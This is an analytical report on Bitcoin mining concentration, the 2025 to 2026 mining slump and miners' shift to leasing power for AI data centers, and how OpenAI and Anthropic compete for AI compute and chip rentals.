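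A larger reward also spreads mining out when miners have limited capacity. In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, which has no such limit, doubling the reward makes every miner double its hashrate, so shares stay the same. With limited capacity, the largest miners can't expand that much, so smaller ones gain share, new ones enter, and the total hashrate grows more slowly than the reward. A halving should have the opposite effect and hurt small, inefficient miners most. Capponi and colleagues cite reports that many small Chinese farms closed after the halving of May 2020.

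They tested the prediction about hashrate on 102 observations from January 2017 to April 2021, comparing three-month changes in the network's hashrate with changes in the reward over the previous three months. After the reward doubled, hashrate grew by only about 22% more than it otherwise would have (calculated from their estimate). A capacity limit could explain this, but so could slow deliveries, because many machines take longer than three months to arrive. The observations are two weeks apart and each covers three months, so they overlap heavily and provide less evidence than 102 independent observations would.

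### How large the largest miners are

In a February 2026 JPMorgan count reported by CoinGeek, Bitdeer ranked first among miners with 63.2 EH/s, ahead of MARA with 60.4 EH/s. MARA itself claimed 66.4 EH/s. Mining difficulty rose that month to 144.4 trillion times its initial level, which corresponds to a network of about 1,034 EH/s (calculated).

TheEnergyMag's *The Great Bitcoin Mining Power Shift* (2026) put the network's average for the first quarter lower, at 873 EH/s. TheEnergyMag's later *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* used an updated series that gave 993 EH/s. The two companies' shares are calculated from JPMorgan's count and would change with the network estimate used.

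| Estimate of the network | Bitdeer's share | MARA's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,034 EH/s, from February's difficulty | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 993 EH/s, updated first-quarter average | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| 873 EH/s, earlier first-quarter average | 7.2% | 6.9% |

Fortune's *MARA Holdings* says MARA had "up to 8%" of the network's hash rate in March 2026. At the updated average, 8% would be about 79 EH/s, well above the company's own figure.

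Installed hashrate can also overstate what a miner earns. Bitdeer reported 71 EH/s of capacity at the end of December 2025, about 6% of the network according to an analyst at the investment firm VanEck quoted by ForkLog. But according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Challenges MARA for Top Spot After December Bitcoin Production Jump* (2026), Bitdeer mined 636 bitcoins that month, which implies an average of only 51.2 EH/s. That output was about 4.6% of the new coins issued worldwide. Bitdeer was still switching on new machines during the month.

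No miner in these counts comes near the 26% in the example. Arnosti and Weinberg's formula implies that a miner with 6% of the network has total costs only 6% below hashprice. Active miners' power prices and machines probably differ by more than that, which suggests that something besides dilution limits their size, as Capponi and colleagues propose. Bitdeer's and MARA's shares are also closer to the 10% in Capponi and colleagues' calibration than to the 42% without a capacity limit. But the calibration describes 2020 and 2021 and assumes the number of miners, so the match is only rough.

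Neither model describes a slump well. Both imply that every active miner makes a profit. But CoinGeek put the average cost of mining a bitcoin in February 2026, including machines, at about $20,000 more than its price. By the second quarter, listed miners as a group were not even covering their cash costs, according to CoinShares figures in Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout*. The models also treat buying hardware as a single decision, but miners choose their fleets before they know what hashprice will be. Bitdeer's size in early 2026 partly reflected its unsold machines.

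Listed companies together have a much larger share. TheEnergyMag's *Over 32% of All Bitcoin Now Comes From Public Miners* (2025) found that 18 public and soon-to-be-public companies mined 32.5% of new bitcoins in the second quarter of 2025, up from 21.1% a year earlier. MARA, Cango, IREN and CleanSpark accounted for most of the increase. TheEnergyMag's later series, which covers more companies, puts their share of the network at about 34% in the last quarter of 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, by which time several were cutting back. *Bitcoin miners hold near-peak hashrate share, hashprice dips* (Carter, 2026) reports a higher JPMorgan estimate of about 41% for US-listed miners in early 2026. TheEnergyMag counts coins mined, while JPMorgan appears to count capacity, which could explain part of the difference.

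These companies compete with each other, so none of them is in the position of a single miner with their combined third of the network. When MARA adds machines, it reduces Bitdeer's income as well as its own. Unlisted miners are harder to measure, and one of them could be larger than either company. If no miner has more than about 7% of the network, the whole industry's profit under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula is at most about 7% of the reward, because the squares of the shares cannot add up to more than the largest share.

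### Why pool shares do not measure ownership

Bitcoin mining looks far more concentrated when measured by pool than by who owns the machines. In late 2018, according to Arnosti and Weinberg, four pools found more than half of all blocks and six found more than three quarters. But a pool's operator usually owns only some of the machines, or none. The members pay for the rest, receive most of the coins and can switch to another pool.

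The mining pool GHash.IO came close to 51% of the network in 2014. A pool with a majority could reverse recent payments or block other people's transactions. Capponi and colleagues say that GHash.IO did not seem to intend an attack, but miners still complained and left the pool. An owner of half the network's machines could not have lost its share that way. However, some of GHash.IO's hashrate may have belonged to its operator or partners, since it had called itself a private pool the year before.

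The difference matters for reinvestment because a pool operator can spend only its own income. An operator that ran none of its own machines and charged a 2% fee would earn 0.9% of the total reward from a pool with 45% of the network. Members would decide how to spend the rest of the pool's reward. Capponi and colleagues also cite research by Cong and colleagues finding that larger pools tend to charge higher fees, which slows their growth.

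Pool shares matter for Bitcoin's security because a pool's operator typically chooses which transactions go into a block, although a newer protocol called Stratum V2 lets members choose for themselves. Members can leave if they notice an attack, but only after it has begun.

Pool statistics can also hide concentrated ownership. One company may split its machines among several pools, and Arnosti and Weinberg cite evidence that a few miners receive much of the income within some pools. They also cite a 2017 estimate that 11 large organizations controlled more than half of the network's hashrate, or an average of at least 4.5% each.

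The two measures are unusually close for MARA's pool because the company runs it for its own machines. The pool mined 675 bitcoins in December 2025, about 4.8% of the new coins issued that month. This figure excludes MARA's share of joint ventures in the Middle East.

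## Mining losses and the move to AI data centers, 2025 to 2026

Listed mining companies ran about a third of the Bitcoin network in late 2025. Over the next year, several of them switched off machines and leased the power to AI companies instead. Bitcoin's price had halved, and AI developers needed sites with large electricity connections, which miners already had.

### The fall in price and difficulty

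Bitcoin fell from a peak of $126,000 in October 2025 to $60,000 by February 2026, according to Schwab Asset Management's *Bitcoin Mining Economics and the Pivot to AI*. U.Today's *Bitcoin Miners Are Capitulating* (2026) reports that hashprice dropped from about $49 to $35 a day per PH/s within days in late October. Difficulty fell later, dropping 20% from a record 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025 to 124.93 trillion by mid-June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

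| Date | Bitcoin price | Difficulty (trillions) | Network hashrate (calculated) | Hashprice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $126,000 at its peak | 155.97 | 1,116 EH/s | About $49 before the fall |
| 26 March 2026 | About $69,000 | 133.79 | 958 EH/s | $32.85 |
| Late July 2026 | $63,100 | 126.23 | 904 EH/s | About $32 |
| 2 November 2026 | About $78,000 | 148.36 | 1,062 EH/s | $33.26 |
| Mid-November 2026 | About $64,900 | 134.82 | 965 EH/s | $30.45 |
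| 30 November 2026 | $58,576 | 145.09 | 1,039 EH/s | About $25.70 |

The July figures come from ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), and the 2 November figures come from *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), an article on the German stock site aktiencheck.de. The mid-November price and hashprice come from Teraz.sk's *Bitcoin od začiatku októbra stratil takmer štvrtinu hodnoty* (2026). The end-of-November difficulty comes from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), and the other end-of-November figures come from CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026).

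The March hashprice comes from CoinGeek, which promotes a rival coin, but other evidence supports the figure. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Records Second-Largest Difficulty Drop of 2026* (2026) confirms the difficulty. At that difficulty and a bitcoin price of $69,000, miners would have earned $32.42 a day per PH/s from new coins, plus a little from fees.

Between the October peak and late July, bitcoin's price halved but difficulty fell by 19%, so each unit of hashrate earned about 24% more bitcoin. If difficulty had not fallen, the July hashprice would have been about $26 instead of $32.

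Bitcoin then recovered to about $84,850 on 1 October 2026. Miners switched machines back on, and difficulty climbed to within 5% of its record. The price later fell again, and by 30 November it was 7% lower than in late July. Hashprice had fallen further, by 20%, because difficulty had risen by 15%. At $25.70, hashprice was below June's level of about $27.70, which the data provider MillionMiner had called a record low.

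A single difficulty reset can be misleading. Storms in North America briefly cut the network's computing power to about 700 EH/s in January 2026, and difficulty fell by 11% in February before rising by 14.7% at the next reset. Luck in finding blocks typically changes difficulty by about 2% at a reset, even when no machine starts or stops. The cut of 9.1% on 14 November and the rise of 7.6% on 27 November were too large for luck alone to explain. BTC Mining Markets expected the next reset around 11 December.

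### When a machine should stop

Machines that use 30 joules per trillion hashes draw 30 kilowatts per PH/s, or 720 kilowatt-hours a day. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs $36 a day, compared with $24 for machines that use 20 joules. At the March hashprice of $32.85, before pool fees, staff and other costs, the first group lost $3.15 per PH/s a day and the second made $8.85.

| Joules per trillion hashes | Daily power cost per PH/s | Margin at $49 | Margin at $32.85 | Margin at $25.70 |
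|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $36 | $13.00 | −$3.15 | −$10.30 |
| 20 | $24 | $25.00 | $8.85 | $1.70 |
| 15 | $18 | $31.00 | $14.85 | $7.70 |

If H is hashprice and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour, a machine covers its power as long as it uses no more than

H/(24p)

joules per trillion hashes. At 5 cents, the limit was 27.4 joules in late March and 21.4 at the end of November. A miner with cheaper power could keep older machines running. The 30-joule machine broke even at 4.6 cents in March and 3.6 cents in November.

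Not every machine below the limit has to stop for good, because each one that stops makes mining more profitable for the rest. Suppose that a quarter of the network uses 30 joules per terahash, the rest uses 20, and everyone pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a hashprice of $32.85, all the owners of 30-joule machines lose money. If they all left, hashprice would rise to $43.80 after the next reset, and their machines would be profitable again. Owners stop leaving when hashprice reaches $36, where 30-joule machines break even, after about 9% of the network's hashrate has left. By then the margin on a 20-joule machine has risen from $8.85 to $12 without its owner buying any new machines.

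Mining difficulty falls only at the next reset, and slower blocks delay that reset. With 9% of the hashrate gone, the 2,016 blocks between resets take more than 15 days. A further fall in bitcoin's price can also cancel out the benefit of lower difficulty. Teraz.sk reports that after the November difficulty cut, a unit of hashrate earned 9.5% more bitcoin than a week earlier, but its income in dollars fell from $31.95 to $30.45.

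### Running costs and full costs

Company accounts for 2026 show that mining costs far more when the price of the machines is included. *Bitcoin Miners Turn to AI as Difficulty Squeezes Profit* (Jones, 2026) cites a filing by the mining company CleanSpark, which spent $44,406 on energy for each bitcoin in the quarter to 30 June and received $71,692. With depreciation, the cost was $96,277. CleanSpark was better off running its machines than leaving them idle, but it wasn't earning back what it had paid for them.

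Riot Platforms, another large American miner, was in a similar position in the third quarter. Mining each bitcoin cost it $39,265 excluding depreciation, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin gegen KI* (2026). Another aktiencheck.de article, *MARA Aktie* (2026), puts the cost including depreciation at $78,805 and the average value of the coins at $70,855.

Depreciation is based on what a company paid for its machines, often during a boom, so it can overstate the cost of mining with machines bought today. But even cheap machines could take years to pay for themselves. If a miner bought 15-joule machines at $18 per TH/s, or $18,000 per PH/s, and paid 5 cents for power, it would recover the purchase price in 1.6 years at a constant hashprice of $49, 3.3 years at $32.85 and 6.4 years at $25.70. The halving expected in 2028 makes the longer periods especially risky.

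Published industry averages combine these different costs. The Block's *Crypto mining and AI-related stocks surge as bitcoin trades below $60,000* (2026) cites an estimate of $62,000 per bitcoin for electricity alone in November. CoinShares put average cash costs at about $75,500 in the second quarter. JPMorgan put total costs at about $78,000 in June, and CoinGeek's figure for March was $78,600. All four figures were above the November price, but a miner with efficient machines and cheap power could still make money.

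A miner that could lease its site also had to count forgone rent as a cost of mining. Mining could therefore be less profitable than leasing, even if the machines easily covered their electricity bills.

### What the same power earned from AI

Many miners moved into colocation, renting powered and cooled space to customers who bring their own computers. Others bought AI chips and sold computing power themselves, a business known as AI cloud. TheEnergyMag compared revenue per megawatt-hour in early September 2026.

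| Use of the power | Revenue per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Mining with Bitmain's S21 Pro | $113.45 |
| Mining with Bitmain's newer S23 Hyd | $179.13 |
| Colocation, median | $174.90 |
| AI cloud, median | $940.74 |

Colocation earned no more than the best mining machine, but a miner pays for machines and electricity out of its revenue, whereas a colocation tenant supplies its own computers and may also pay the power bill. The rent is usually fixed by contract for years, while lower hashprice would have cut the S21 Pro's revenue to about $71 and the S23 Hyd's to about $113 by the end of November (calculated).

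The AI cloud figure is much higher because customers also pay for chips, networking and software. The seller bears the risk that its chips will stand idle or become obsolete. Bitdeer had the highest AI cloud revenue per megawatt-hour in the comparison, at about $1,213, but the segment's reported costs exceeded its revenue.

Schwab argues for keeping some mining alongside AI, because customers use AI models mostly during business hours and miners could use the power at other times. The argument applies better to a company selling computing by the hour than to a landlord, whose tenant normally pays for the capacity even when not using it.

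### Contracts signed and revenue received

By November 2026 miners had announced AI leases worth tens of billions of dollars, but most of the data centers had not been built yet. The next table shows contract value separately from third-quarter revenue.

| Company | AI contracts | AI or data center revenue, third quarter | Mining revenue, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Over $700 million a year for capacity already billed | $215.4 million | At most $17.5 million (calculated) |
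| TeraWulf | About $19 billion over 20 years, Anthropic lease only | $63.0 million | $13.2 million |
| Riot | About $38 billion over all lease terms | $18.4 million | $116 million |
| Hut 8 | About $26.6 billion over base terms | First data hall due in 2027 | Not given |

Core Scientific had gone furthest in the move to AI data centers. According to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026), the company had nearly 50% fewer miners online at the end of September than at the end of 2025, and planned to stop mining by December. It was billing for 485 megawatts of colocation and finishing about 100 more for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company. Its adjusted operating earnings, which exclude depreciation and some other costs, rose from $41.1 million to $133.6 million in one quarter. Its net income of $1.18 billion includes a large accounting gain on warrants (rights to buy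 the company's shares), so it is a poor guide to the business.

TeraWulf's mining revenue fell by 69% in a year, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). Its lease revenue came from 102 megawatts at Lake Mariner in New York. The Anthropic lease is for another site, in Kentucky, where TeraWulf (2026) expects to deliver the first capacity in late 2027. TeraWulf's large net profit came from an accounting gain, and it had an operating loss of $88.2 million.

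These projects cost far more than AI customers were paying. TheEnergyMag found that 14 miners and AI data center companies spent $18.6 billion on buildings and equipment in one quarter. For the six landlords in the group that already had regular AI revenue, spending was nearly 15 times revenue. Lenders supplied part of the difference. TeraWulf raised its credit line from $250 million to $400 million, and Google agreed to provide a credit backstop (a form of guarantee) for the planned financing of the Anthropic site. Hut 8 arranged a $1.07 billion credit line (Hut 8, 2026).

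MARA was at an earlier stage and still adding mining machines. Its hashrate rose by 18% in the third quarter, and its share of block rewards rose from 5.0% to 5.4%, according to an earlier aktiencheck.de article, also titled *MARA Aktie* (2026). MARA reported a production cost of $30.80 a day per PH/s. That left a margin of about 7% at the end of October, but at the hashprice a month later, MARA would have lost about $5 a day per PH/s.

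MARA raised much of its money by selling bitcoin it had saved. It sold 26,984 bitcoins in the first nine months of 2026 and another 13,597 afterwards, for about $1.1 billion. It used about $750 million of the later proceeds to repay bitcoin-backed loans for the Long Ridge power plant. The earlier article's third-quarter figure of 17,488 probably includes sales made after September, because that figure and the 15,133 bitcoins MARA sold in March add up to more than the nine-month total.

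MARA completed its purchase of the plant's owner on 30 November, which more than quadrupled the generating capacity it owned. The Block reports that MARA could expand its 200-megawatt mining site in Ohio into an AI complex of up to 600 megawatts.

### What the sites and the chips were worth

Mining chips were cheap in the slump because only other miners could use them. In November 2025, Bitmain opened bidding on S19k Pro machines at $5.50 per TH/s (TheEnergyMag, 2025). These machines use about 23 joules per trillion hashes, so enough machines to draw one megawatt would have cost about $240,000 at that price. With power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and the March hashprice, a buyer would have needed nearly three years to recover the money.

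A megawatt of power was worth much more to an AI tenant than to a Bitcoin miner. TeraWulf's Anthropic lease covers 401 megawatts for computers, at an average rent of about $2.4 million a year per megawatt. Part of that rent has to cover construction, which TeraWulf expects to cost $8 million to $10 million per megawatt at its Lake Mariner data centers. If the Anthropic site in Kentucky costs $9 million per megawatt and investors want 10% a year over the 20-year lease, construction takes about $1.1 million of the annual rent per megawatt and leaves $1.3 million.

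A miner using the same megawatt to run machines that use 15 joules per terahash would have cleared about $360,000 a year at the March hashprice, before paying for the machines. Even if TeraWulf bought the tenant's electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its lease would leave about $900,000 a year before other running costs. This large advantage depends on TeraWulf finishing the buildings and the tenant continuing to pay.

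Companies were also willing to buy whole sites. Hut 8 agreed to buy two in Texas that already had power and could reach 230 megawatts. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific in July 2025. Shareholders objected that the price was too low, according to Weiss (2025), and the deal did not go through. Core Scientific also had valuable leases, so the offer doesn't show what its land and power alone were worth, but few buyers would have offered that much for its mining machines.

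Miners could reuse their power connections for AI more easily than their buildings. AI computers draw more power in the same space and need more cooling, and Jones reports that the miner IREN wrote down the value of some data center assets, as well as mining equipment, while converting its sites. Location also matters because, as the head of the mining host 2Bminer told Teraz.sk, some remote places have plenty of electricity but no reliable high-speed connection. Such sites can still suit miners, who sometimes manage with satellite internet.

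The reinvestment loop in mining weakened because companies with suitable sites could earn more by using their money and electricity elsewhere. Schwab notes that miners used to sell bitcoin to upgrade their machines or meet debts, but were now selling it to pay for AI data centers. Riot sold 20,264 bitcoins for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly for that purpose, and had only 2,418 left.

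### How much of the fall was due to AI

The economist Saifedean Ammous argues that mining's weakness is structural, according to CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* (2026). He says that AI companies now compete with miners for power, and that bitcoin's price must rise by almost 19% a year, enough to double in four years, to make up for halvings. But that requirement assumes the network stays the same size. If some miners leave, the rest can earn the same income at a lower bitcoin price.

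TheEnergyMag estimates that the network lost 114 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Listed miners other than Bitdeer lost 69 EH/s, equal to 60% of that fall. Not all of their cuts made room for AI. Cango, which dropped from 44.8 EH/s to an estimated 16.5, was also retiring inefficient machines and moving others to cheaper power. Bitdeer added 19 EH/s with machines it made itself.

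The rebound in October suggests that bitcoin's price affected the network as a whole more than the move to AI did. Core Scientific was still removing machines that autumn, yet difficulty came within 5% of its record once mining paid better. Other miners had replaced most of the lost hashrate, and the companies still mining had to share the reward with them.

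## How OpenAI and Anthropic compete for AI chips

Anthropic, TeraWulf's future tenant in Kentucky, told investors in November 2026 that customers wanted more compute than it could supply, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). OpenAI, its closest competitor, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Both companies have been adding chips faster than the rest of the world, but together they used only about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They rent nearly all of their compute, some of it from competitors.

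### How much compute each developer uses

The research organization Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of one Nvidia H100, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover compute used for research, training and serving customers. The last two columns are calculated.

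| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6.2% | 8.3% |
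| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3.8% | 5.1% |

The number of AI chips running worldwide is uncertain because chips take time to install. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The five developers therefore used 38% of the running total in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch's own ranges are 10% to 15% for OpenAI, and 15% to 20% for OpenAI and Anthropic together. The rest ran other companies' models, systems that recommend posts and ads, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

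Epoch has the most information about OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing speed, Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had recently sold. It works out how many of those chips a megawatt can run and adds up their speeds. It then repeats the calculation many times with different values for uncertain quantities, such as the installation delay, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

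Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this figure against OpenAI's cloud spending, and the two methods agree closely. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the prices of the time would have rented about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Epoch starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and allows for a wide error because OpenAI is a competitor and may be biased. That figure would give Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip, since it relies heavily on Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. For Google and Meta, Epoch knows roughly how many chips the parent company owns but has to estimate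 how many the AI labs can use.

### How fast their shares are growing

Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would grow by a third each year. A developer that starts with a share s₀ would reach a share s after

ln(s/s₀) / ln(4/3)

years. From 10%, the low end of Epoch's range, OpenAI would need 5.6 years to reach 50%. From 15% it would need 4.2 years, and from the middle of the range, 12.5%, it would need 4.8 years and get there in late 2030. If Anthropic kept the same pace, the two together would reach half in 3.2 to 4.2 years.

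These dates depend heavily on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. Epoch's estimates from cloud spending and from power agree for 2025, but its spending estimate for 2024 is higher, at about 506,000 H100-equivalents compared with 384,000. Using the spending estimates, OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of only 3.2 in 2025. Its share would then grow by about 8% a year and take about 18 years to rise from 12.5% to 50%.

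Early figures for 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic are both still gaining. Forecasters cited by Epoch expected each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Spending is an imperfect measure of chips, because a dollar buys fewer chips when developers bid up the price.

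Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can keep increasing its compute faster than the world's total grows for long. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, they can add chips only as fast as the industry makes them. Epoch calculates that if they kept quadrupling their compute every year after that point, investment in AI chips and data centers would have to more than double annually. That investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output.

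### Patel's forecast for 2028

The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold most of the world's compute sooner than Epoch's growth rates imply. In the August 2026 podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated that they were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027. He expected the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to over 200.

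The next table is based on his figures. It uses 45% for 2027 and 75% for 2028, the midpoint of the 70% to 80% he says the two would need to reach 100 gigawatts together. The starting world total is 200 minus his three years of additions.

| End of year | Added worldwide | Taken by the two developers | Their total | World total | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | n/a | n/a | 4 GW | 50 GW | 8% |
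| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 13 GW | 80 GW | 16% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 35.5 GW | 130 GW | 27% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 75% | 88 GW | 200 GW | 44% |

Measured in gigawatts, the two developers still have less than half. Patel concludes that they have "most" because he counts computing speed, and he estimates that the newest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. If every watt added from 2026 counts three times as much as one added earlier, the two have 51% at the end of 2028. The starting total of 50 gigawatts also looks too high, because Epoch's 16 million H100-equivalents would draw only about 18 gigawatts at OpenAI's mix of chips. Starting from 18 gigawatts raises the final share to 55%.

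Whichever total is right, whether the two companies reach a majority depends on their share of the compute added in 2028. They start with less than half of the world's compute, so they can't reach half unless they take more than half of the additions in some year. If they took 50% of the 2028 additions instead of 75%, they would end with 41% to 44% of the world's compute, with the other assumptions unchanged.

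Patel expects such a large share mainly because the two developers can earn more from a chip than anyone else can. He says a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, while Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt has reached $50 million or more. Owners who can't match that would do better to rent their chips to Anthropic than to use them. SpaceX has already rented Anthropic much of the capacity it built for its own AI lab.

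Anthropic's accounts support the ratio for the chips that serve customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.3 billion, nearly seven times as much, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). But serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending. Nearly all the rest went to research, training and internal use of its models, which it needs to keep the models competitive. Its revenue per dollar of total compute spending was $2.08 in the second quarter and about $1.72 (calculated) in the third.

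That leaves Anthropic much less able to outbid others than Patel's comparison suggests. In the third quarter, it spent $9.9 billion on compute and earned $2.5 billion in adjusted operating income, so a 25% rise in the price of all its compute would have used up that income. Long contracts protect it from such a rise on most of its capacity, so it can afford to pay SpaceX far more than the usual price for an extra block of chips, but it couldn't pay that much for all its compute.

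Patel himself raises several problems with the forecast. Anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download an open-weight model (one published for others to run) and make a profit at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. To win 70% of the market, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to drive these buyers out, which he thinks could take $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to give up that much capacity at any price. OpenAI and Anthropic were also holding back their best models for safety reasons, which reduced their potential earnings per chip, and some American states were restricting new data centers.

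Two other pieces of evidence support this conclusion. Epoch notes that other customers have already reserved much of the remaining compute in long-term contracts. Anthropic's growth also slowed after Patel spoke (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue grew by a factor of about 2.4 between the first and second quarters, but by about 1.5 between the second and third (calculated). Growth of 50% in three months is still very fast, but a forecast that extends the spring's pace to 2028 would be far too high.

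### Renting and owning

In AI, the company that controls compute may not own the chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. In Bitcoin mining, the company that decides what a machine does usually owns it, although this is less clear when miners join pools.

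An AI developer that rents compute can grow without paying for buildings and chips upfront, but when the contract ends, the owner can raise the rent or take the chips back for its own AI lab. A developer that rents 20% of the world's compute therefore has a less secure position than one that owns 20%.

A developer that rents compute still bears the risk of a slump. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months of September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). An earlier prospectus gave a total of $518 billion over ten years. About 80% of that was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to Reuters reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).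 Anthropic would have to keep paying in a slump, whereas a miner that owns its machines can switch them off and lose only what it has already spent.

About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030, according to the amended filing from early November. That is an average of roughly $105 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace (both calculated). Anthropic's revenue therefore needs to grow by more than half to cover these payments alone. At its recent growth rate, revenue would reach that level within a few months, but the commitments last for years.

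Both developers are starting to acquire their own hardware, partly because of price. OpenAI is designing a chip. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, and Patel says the company is buying Google's chips to install with a partner, Fluidstack. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute secured through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements.

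### Who gains when developers bid against each other

The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Owners of chips not yet promised to customers gained immediately.

SpaceX was in that position. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, for a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Patel puts SpaceX's prices to Anthropic and Google at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Epoch estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. The table shows how long an owner would take to recover the $38 billion at different rents, excluding interest and taxes.

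| Annual rent per megawatt | Years to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.2 |
| $15 million | 2.7 |
| $25 million | 1.6 |
| $40 million | 1.0 |

Most cloud companies can't charge SpaceX's prices because they need a signed customer before they can borrow the money to build. They agree on the rent years in advance, so the AI developer renting the compute benefits if prices then rise. SpaceX and Meta can build with their own resources first and look for the highest bidder later. Patel expects most compute to keep selling for less than $20 million per megawatt until at least the end of 2027, even if the last few gigawatts cost much more.

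High rents then lead suppliers to raise their prices. If SpaceX can recover the price of a data center in a year, Nvidia has good reason to charge it more for chips, and Nvidia's own suppliers can then charge Nvidia more. Bitmain similarly priced its mining machines according to what miners expected to earn. Patel says that memory makers have raised prices quickly while TSMC, the foundry, has raised them slowly, so TSMC now captures far less of the value than the memory makers.

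Epoch's cost estimates are consistent with his view on memory. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by 2026. Some of the rise could have happened because newer chips carry more memory, not because memory prices rose. The figure also measures chip companies' spending, not memory makers' profits, so it is only indirect evidence of who gains.

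Prices can stay high because factories are slow to expand. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of these machines a year by 2030, although AI developers' demand would justify more. His interviewer estimated that a $6 billion factory investment adds capacity for a gigawatt of chips a year, and that each gigawatt in use earns about $100 billion a year. Patel's own figures for Anthropic are lower, at $50 billion to a little over $60 billion, but even a quarter of the interviewer's estimate would far exceed the cost of the factory. Patel says expansion is slow because each supplier sees only its own customers' orders, so news of the demand takes years to reach Carl Zeiss.

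AI developers still keep part of the gain. After the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had about 66 cents left from each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 2 cents a year earlier. Its adjusted operating margin then fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third as it bought expensive short-term capacity, so some of what customers paid was already going to chip owners. Customers may have gained more than any of these companies. Patel thinks firms such as the trading company Jane Street make far more from using the models than Anthropic does from selling them.

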